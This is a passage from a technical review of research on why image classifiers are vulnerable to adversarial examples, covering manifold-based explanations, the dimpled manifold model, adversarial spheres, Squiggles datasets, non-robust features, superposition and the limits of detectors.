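| On-manifold | √r / √(2 + τ²) | (√r + τ√(2 log 2r)) / (2 + τ²) |

Their assumptions allow τ² to be at most about r/D. At that value, the limits on Euclidean length settle near a multiple of √r for both kinds of attack, and neither kind is much shorter. The off-manifold limit on the change per pixel shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, because the attack can spread the same length over more pixels. Increasing the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 makes this limit about eight times smaller, while the on-manifold limit hardly changes.

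To test the prediction, they added grey borders to handwritten digits, which raises the number of pixels without adding information. Wider borders made the network easier to fool. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Between 64 by 64 and 320 by 320 pixels, the number of values rose 25-fold, while one estimate of the data's own dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to a given change per pixel. Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier.

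The theorem supports the cause claim less than it first seems to. In this model, the trained network's off-manifold weights come from the clusters' shifts, and the attack moves an input against the shifts of its own class and towards those of the other. These shifts are small, but they predict the label in the training data. The attack therefore works because the network has learned a real pattern that people would ignore, not because it lacks training data.

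Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the decisive quantity is the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. To measure it, they started from random noise and adjusted an image until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real images of one class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the dimension was lower for the more robust ones, down to about 250.

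This agrees with the cause claim, because the networks confidently label a vast range of images unlike anything in their training data. But the search for these images stops as soon as the network is confident, which takes only a very small change if the network is easy to fool. The resulting images are still mostly the noise that the search started from, and pure noise would have a dimension of 3,072. The high dimension may therefore largely reflect how easy the network is to fool, and the correlation with robustness may partly result from how the images were made.

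### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation of how the boundary between two classes comes to lie so close to the data. They trained a network on red and blue points placed in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it below the red clusters and above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

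"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the low-dimensional manifold containing the training data. In the dimpling phase, it bends just enough to pass each cluster on the correct side. These shallow dimples are easier to learn than high walls between the classes, and nothing in the training data penalises them. A short step off the manifold then changes the label, even though the nearest training point of the other class may be far away. The step need not look like the other class, which would explain why adversarial changes tend to look like noise.

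To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to k numbers and then rebuild it. Varying the k numbers slightly gives k directions along the approximate manifold. They compared each attack's total length with the length of its part along the manifold, and also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold. The fourth row of the table gives the value expected for a random vector.

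| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold directions, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Attack length ÷ on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random vector, √(n/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues conclude that attacks are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, which is also true of most random changes. Compared with random vectors, the attacks leaned towards the manifold more on MNIST and ImageNet, and slightly less on CIFAR-10.

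In the last row, an attack along the manifold has to go about four to six times as far. This may not be stronger evidence, because most of the extra distance could come from having fewer directions available, whatever those directions are. Restricting an attack to any k directions makes it longer. If the network is roughly linear near the image and the k directions are random, the expected factor is again √(n/k), or 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The measured factors are close to these on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and much lower on MNIST.

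The manifold is also uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructed images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the attacks had a length of about 0.3. The approximate manifold is therefore much farther from a clean image than the attacked image is. Shamir and colleagues used only the approximate manifold's directions, but these may not match the true manifold's directions at the image. The directions are still meaningful, since attacks along them made visible changes, such as giving an airplane the colours and shape of a bird.

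In a 2021 video of the same title, Yannic Kilcher disagreed with the model, proposed a rival "stretchy feature model" and released code for replicating the experiments. Salvatore and colleagues object to off-manifold explanations in general, arguing that adversarial examples also occur on the manifold. The behaviour in the toy examples is clear, and Melamed and colleagues later proved that steep slopes off the data arise when the data lie in a flat subspace. They leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

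### When the cause is known but detection still fails

In the idealised setting, the detection claim is also true. A detector can measure the length of an input's component perpendicular to P, which is zero for every normal input and positive for every input perturbed as the theorems describe. Projecting the perturbed input onto P would restore the original. An adaptive attacker could evade these defences only by avoiding the perpendicular directions, and then could not exploit the weights that training did not change. The digits with grey borders come close to this case, since a program could check that every border pixel is still exactly the right shade of grey.

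For photographs, the perpendicular part of a normal input is not zero. The pixel variances of CIFAR-10 add up to about 189 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. About 5% of that variance lies outside the 216 leading components, so a typical clean photograph has a perpendicular part about 3.1 long. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the CW attack on CIFAR-10 needed a change about 0.17 long on average. Even if the whole change lay outside the leading components, it would typically lengthen the perpendicular part by only about 0.15%, too little to distinguish from the normal variation between photographs.

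One of the two claims can be true without the other because they depend on different comparisons. Training can neglect a direction if the data vary much less along it than along the leading directions. A detector can pick up an attack along that direction only if the data's variation there is small compared with the attack. CIFAR-10 can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Using only the directions with the least variance would make the detector more sensitive, but Carlini and Wagner tested the principal-component detector that did this and found no usable difference on CIFAR-10.

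## Artificial datasets whose true manifold is known

Researchers cannot use photographs to settle whether adversarial images lie off the data manifold, because nobody knows exactly where that manifold is. Even its number of dimensions is uncertain. Haldar and colleagues list standard estimates of 38, 13 and 15 for MNIST digits and 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the three methods disagree even about which dataset has more dimensions. Kindermans and Staats (2022) add in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that lenses and file compression leave small distortions in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to say when a distorted photograph stops being a natural one.

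With artificial data, researchers write the program that generates the examples, so they know which inputs it can produce and what the correct labels are. They can then confine an attack to those inputs and see whether it still succeeds.

### Errors on the surface of a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each data point is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which. A classifier that measured the point's distance from the centre would make no errors.

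"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its sphere and its true label cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

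The distance of 0.18 looks less small next to the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. A step of 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere reaches the midpoint between the classes. But that midpoint lies off both spheres and has no true label, while the errors lie on the inner sphere.

The claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions is false for this dataset. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so misclassified points have the same density as every other point on the sphere, and even a perfect density model could not flag them.

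The cause claim does better, as a simpler network shows. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and chooses the outer sphere if the result is positive. The squares z_i² add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect if every α_i lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. It learned such a solution from an unlimited supply of training points. With only a million training points, more than half of the α_i ended up outside the range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

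A random point's squared length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the α_i that are too high and those that are too low average out. An attacker can instead concentrate the length in coordinates where α_i is too high. Suppose one α_i is 1.5 and the others average 0.8. The network then misclassifies a point on the inner sphere once that coordinate holds about 29% of the squared length. In a random point it holds about 0.2%, so the training data practically never includes a point misclassified this way. This region is unexplored in training even though the data distribution's density is no lower there than anywhere else on the sphere.

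More data alone is not enough to prevent adversarial errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from an error-free solution and kept training it, the attack could find errors again after 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which kept improving while the worst-case loss got much worse.

### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

An error region too small to show up in 20 million samples can still be close to nearly every point because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure.

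The squares of the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045. If we choose one direction as north, a point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, and 99% of the sphere's surface lies within 0.12 of the equator. The same is true whichever direction we choose. More generally, a distribution is concentrated in this sense if most of its probability lies close to every set that is not too small.

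A set of errors is farthest from the other points, on average, when it forms a cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends only 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, it extends 84 degrees, to within 6 degrees of the equator, where almost all the other points are.

Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a bound. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d to the nearest error is at most about

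d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. The bound applies to any classifier, however it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to the limit, so on this dataset the average distance can increase much only if the network makes far fewer errors.

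Handwritten digits behave differently. For an ordinary network that misread 0.7% of MNIST digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average, so the geometry of the data does not force errors to be as close as the network's were. A second region, cut across a direction of very low variance, contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average. It resembles the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described. For digits, the direction of the error region can therefore affect the distance to the nearest error more than the error rate does.

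### On-manifold attacks and ordinary test errors

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared standard attacks with attacks confined to a manifold of images. Their artificial dataset, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in many typefaces, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. A known program, the decoder, generates each image from a short code, so the manifold is known. For handwritten letters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), whose manifolds are unknown, they trained generative models to approximate them.

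An on-manifold attack changes the code instead of the pixels, so the decoder always produces another image of the same class. For a standard attack on a FONTS image, the distance from the manifold was the difference between the attacked image and the closest image found by searching over codes. For the other datasets, it was the distance from the attacked image to a flat approximation of the manifold, defined by the 50 nearest training images.

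The standard attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle. Random noise also does this, so the result is weak evidence, as it was for the attacks that Shamir and colleagues measured.

On-manifold attacks, which altered the codes, also caused errors, but these became rarer as the networks' ordinary test error fell. Vulnerability to standard attacks did not follow test error. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, found by searching instead of by chance in a test set. Training on such examples also made the networks more accurate on clean images.

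If this is right, the two kinds of adversarial example need different remedies. Better generalisation would reduce on-manifold errors, but a very accurate network could still fail off the manifold.

The evidence from the three natural datasets is weaker because a generative model can produce images that no person would write or photograph. FONTS avoids this problem, but Kindermans and Staats object that the study, like the one with spheres, put each class on a separate manifold. Real classes can blend into each other, as when a handwritten 1 gradually becomes a 7. An attack along the manifold may then reach an image that people also find ambiguous, where a mistake would be more excusable.

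### Curves with labels that a program can check

Kindermans and Staats designed their Squiggles datasets to include such borderline cases. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier has to determine whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they studied most, the program uses 1,200 random numbers to define a sum of sine waves, then computes 100 points along the resulting curve and draws them. A geometry library checks whether the line through these points crosses itself, so the researchers could recompute the true label after any change to the 1,200 numbers.

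A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million different images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The same network reached only 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 images, so the task is harder than the first result suggests.

The most successful on-manifold attack reduced accuracy to 94.8%. An attack on the pixels with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%. The first attack changes the 1,200 numbers and the second changes pixels, and the two also differ in size. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, including one 64 times as large as the most successful, and none reduced accuracy further. Larger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify.

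The Squiggles result is better evidence than the comparison by Shamir and colleagues, in which on-manifold attacks succeeded but had to move inputs farther. On-manifold attacks have fewer directions to choose from, which could explain the extra distance in that comparison but does not so easily explain why moving farther failed to help on Squiggles.

The two attacks also caused different kinds of mistakes. Kindermans and Staats measured an image's difficulty by estimating the smallest change to its 1,200 numbers that would change its true label. Only 6% of ordinary test images were within 0.01875 of such a change, the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the images that the network misread without any attack. Errors from on-manifold attacks also tended to be closer to the true boundary than ordinary images. Many of these misread images show a crossing so slight that a person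 might miss it, which is why the paper's title calls such errors excusable. Pixel attacks worked on almost any image, including curves with large, obvious loops.

### Training on the space around the manifold

If networks fail off the manifold because training never constrained them there, adding training data in that region should help. Kindermans and Staats trained another network on curves with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. Under the same pixel attack of length 0.15, its accuracy was 92.84%, and about 92% of the errors had disappeared.

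This experiment is some of the best evidence for the cause claim, because it changes the training data and the failures mostly go away. The paper describes the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images now lie inside it. That description needs qualifying in 3,600 dimensions, because the noise has a typical length of 4.8 and practically none of the training images would be within 0.15 of a clean curve. Attacked images have high density under the noisy distribution, but training samples almost never fall near them, just as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its centre. The network evidently learned from much larger changes to ignore small ones in general.

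Noise training did not remove all the errors, and PGD still fooled the network far more often than random noise of the same length. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves, and the attacks were concentrated at meaningful places such as a near-crossing. But when Kindermans and Staats split these attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect came from the off-manifold part. A few errors were on curves far from the true boundary, and they acknowledge that such errors could come from useful but fragile features in the data.

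Defending the network also became harder at higher resolution. With images of 120 by 120 pixels, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%. A noise-trained network kept 96.50% accuracy under a pixel attack of length 0.15. These images have four times as many pixels as the earlier ones, so the same average change per pixel doubles the attack's length to 0.30, which reduced accuracy to 88.52%. Noise training had helped much less in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats attribute the difference partly to those datasets' ambiguous labels and smaller size.

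### Higher resolution and the limits of the theorems

Several later theorems extended the argument about spheres to other distributions, and some apply even to perfect classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examined whether real images meet the theorems' conditions.

One theorem, by Shafahi and others, concerns images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images form a cube with a volume of 1. Take any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. The probability that a random image of that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an adversarial example is at least

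1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of images. This holds for any number of pixels, so in a large image the change per pixel could be tiny.

But real classes occupy only a minute part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box, aligned to the principal components, that contains all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10^−1067. The highest density must then be at least 10^1067, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance of about 23 between two images made of random pixels.

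The volume is a rough estimate, because the researchers had only 300 photographs per class and had to generate 100 altered copies of each. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact volume. If the exponent were a hundredth as large, the theorem would still imply nothing about changes shorter than about 2.6. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length only 1.7.

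Small volumes make robust classifiers possible in principle if the classes are far enough apart, but they don't make ordinary networks robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated pictures, each scaled to four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for AI-generated pictures.

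The total Euclidean length of the change needed, however, rose by factors of about 2.7, 1.6 and 1.3, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. Attacks on large images are harder to see because they spread over more pixels. This broadly matches what Haldar and colleagues predicted for off-manifold attacks, whose size per pixel should shrink as the gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the data grows. But the attacks in this study could move in any direction, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

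### Why the datasets give different answers

Much of the difference between the Spheres and Squiggles results probably comes from the number of directions that lead off the manifold. A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 directions along its surface and one that leaves it, so almost any attack on it has to be on-manifold. A Squiggles image depends on the positions of 100 points, or 200 coordinates, so at least 3,400 of its 3,600 pixel directions lead off the manifold. If CIFAR-10 photographs vary in about 30 directions, they resemble Squiggles much more than spheres in this respect.

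The bound for spheres is also weaker when the manifold has fewer dimensions. With an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error could be about 0.42 in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.10 in 500. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the attack found no errors when they trained the network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. If photographs behaved like low-dimensional spheres, a well-trained classifier would have few on-manifold errors close to ordinary images.

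However, that inference relies on dimension estimates that may be too low. Salvatore and colleagues note that one common method, which uses the two nearest neighbours of each point, underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it.

Their own toy model shows that simple geometry may reveal little about the size of real attacks. It treats the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class as an ellipsoid and calculates how far a random point is from it. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change allowed under the usual CIFAR-10 cap of 8/255.

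The Squiggles network was trained on 66 million correctly labeled images, and its few on-manifold errors were mostly on hard cases. Networks trained on photographs have less data and noisier labels, so if on-manifold errors rise and fall with ordinary test error, as Stutz and colleagues found, these networks should make more of them, including some on images that people find easy.

Whether adversarial inputs can be detected also depends on the dataset. A clean Squiggles image can be reproduced exactly from a curve, so a detector could search for the curve that best reproduces an image and flag any remaining difference. But if images with the noise used in training count as normal, noise of length 4.8 hides an attack of length 0.15. On the spheres, a density detector cannot find errors, because every error has the same probability density as the point it came from.

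## Adversarial perturbations as features that predict the label

According to the cause claim, adversarial errors come from something missing from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that the errors come from faint patterns in the data that people don't notice but that predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and attackers then change the patterns.

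They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, which is broader than the network activations used by detectors. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and f has mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every image:

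E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image contains a signal of 0.01·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value barely helps predict the class, but averaging all the values reduces the noise to about 0.0018, so the sign of the average almost always gives the right class. An attacker who lowers every value by 0.02, about 5/255, moves the average from 0.01 to −0.01, the most typical value for the other class.

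### Training on wrongly labelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and use PGD to make the classifier assign the image to it, with a change of Euclidean length at most 0.5.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, although it still looks like the original.
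4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version the targets were random, and in the other each class's target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog was labeled "frog". Both versions were also run on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

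| Accuracy on ordinary test images (%) | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original images | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Trained on altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Trained on altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result for fixed targets is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label ordinary cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. Instead, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

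Perturbations made of meaningless off-manifold noise should not produce this result. Suppose the attack only pushed images in directions that natural images never use, where the first classifier had kept its random starting weights. A new network could learn to link each noise pattern to its target class, but this would not help it classify ordinary test images, which contain no such patterns. With fixed targets, accuracy should even fall below the 10% expected from guessing, because the visible animals would mislead the network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make essentially this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

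Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on different images, which was hard to explain if adversarial inputs lay in accidental pockets. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original classifier.

The basic result has held up. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers reproduced it independently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

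### Removing the non-robust features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-layer activations as the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. Faint patterns left over from the random starting image did not predict this label, so learning them would not help a new network classify the training images.

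| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training, robust-feature images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the vulnerability cannot come entirely from the training method. But the network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, where the network trained on the changed data had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks of that size still exploited non-robust features. They argue that this happens because robust features can be built out of non-robust ones, so a dataset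 cannot force a network to use only the robust combination.

### Could something else explain the relabelling result?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features can leak into the random-target version. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and a classifier can learn from even this weak signal when the visible content is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier that used only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target images, so leakage does not explain the result for the fixed-target version.

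Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from mislabeled images without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions, was 49.7% accurate on the test set. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained only on those pictures and labels then classified 91.0% of handwritten digits correctly. In his view, the labels pass on what the first network learned.

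Engstrom and colleagues replied that the features passed on do work on real data, as they had claimed from the start. For example, a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, and green does help to recognise frogs. Still, the clothing experiment weakens the argument about meaningless noise, because a network's answers on inputs far from its training data can evidently reveal a lot about what it learned.

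### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks for which the relabelling experiment fails in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He pictured the usual attack direction as the sum of an on-manifold part, which adds features of the target class, and an off-manifold part that is essentially random. To keep mainly the off-manifold part, he searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still give the correct label. Both attacks in the table changed pixels by at most 8/255 and fooled the original network about 99% of the time.

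| (%) | Also fools a new network | Retrained network gives correct label | Retrained network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned only from the visible objects, as the noise account predicts. The first classifier's errors determined these images' labels too, so Wallace's explanation works only if the errors involve useful features.

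Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust network. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples by itself, as Tanay and Griffin had proposed. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

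Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts and measured how far an attack on the original changed the copies' average prediction. If the shift was less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, they called the attack an adversarial bug, meaning that it probably exploited a quirk of one network. By this measure, bugs made up 39.6% of successful PGD attacks at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. This assumes that separately trained networks learn the same features, so an attack on a useful feature that only one network had learned would count as a bug.

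The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average length of the change needed to manipulate useful features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised this average to 1.61.

Bugs should also be easier to detect. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of images made with Nakkiran's method returned to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary PGD images kept the wrong one. The perturbations were large, at 16/255, but the result suggests that detectors testing whether a prediction survives mild changes will miss many attacks that use real features.

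### Concepts that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed an explanation based on how networks store concepts. Researchers often model a concept, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store 100 concepts if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one concept also slightly activates every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

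On ordinary inputs only a few concepts are active at once, so the interference is small, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress it. An attacker can activate many concepts together. If 50 concepts each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target concept, raising one of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.01, but raising all 50 by the same amount raises it by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. The more often the inputs were zero, the more of them a network stored in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. For one type of attack, the number of stored features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the one trained without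 it.

No one can yet control superposition in full-sized networks, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, on ResNet-18 networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that reconstruction accuracy is a different proxy from the one used for the small networks. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's directions, and PGD images activated 351.

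Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more directly. They trained networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and PGD found perturbations that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with that attack. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their class directions in the same way, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

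For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, compressing the last layer made the overlaps better predictors of how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for them.

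There is also evidence against superposition as the main cause. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used how evenly a network's activity is spread over an autoencoder's directions to estimate how many concepts the network stores. Adversarial training reduced this number on hard tasks or in small networks, but increased it on easy tasks in networks with spare capacity. Robustness improved even when the number rose, so it does not require less superposition.

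Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave a small network 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs, which reduced superposition because the network had fewer features to store. But the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The weak inputs never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks had an average length of roughly 1, so an attack could easily overwhelm them.

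### Common features in rare combinations

Superposition counts against the simplest version of the cause claim because the attacker uses directions that training shaped to represent real concepts, whereas in the subspace theorems the attacker exploits weights that training never changed. But the network fails because many of these concepts are active together, and ordinary training does little to make it handle combinations that are rare in the training data. Stevinson and colleagues therefore argue that such perturbations will generally be off-manifold, though they did not test this empirically.

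Individual features can therefore be common even when their combination is rare. If each of 20 concepts appears in a tenth of all images, independently of the others, all 20 appear together in only one image in 10^20.

The same distinction applies to the relabelling experiment. An altered picture may have the shape of a cat and the faint texture of a deer. Both are common in the training data, and a new network can learn from the texture because it predicts deer. But natural photographs almost never combine the two. The experiment shows that the perturbation contains useful features, but it doesn't show whether the whole image has low density.

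Part of the cause claim also holds in this account. Shape and texture nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so training on them does not determine which one the network should follow when they conflict. Adversarial training adds examples where they conflict, labelled by shape. More ordinary photographs would not help much, because shape and texture would agree in those too, and a network that uses both is more accurate on them. But more data or earlier stopping should help with errors caused by overfitting, as in the black and white images.

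A detector that checks features one at a time would find nothing unusual about the cat with the deer's texture. A density estimate based on activations that respond mainly to texture could even rate the picture as a typical deer, much as density rose towards the wrong class in Carlini and Wagner's tests. To flag the picture, a detector would have to detect the mismatch between its shape and texture. The number of active directions in Gorton and Lewis's autoencoders might indicate such a mismatch, since it nearly tripled under PGD. But it rose only from 126 to 128 under the one-step FGSM attack, and they did not test an attacker who tries to keep it low.

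## Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar

Most of the attacks described so far start from a normal image, but an attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image and alter it slightly so that the detector accepts it. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no class for apes. A classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly had low confidence on the original photograph, but became overconfident after hardly visible changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value.

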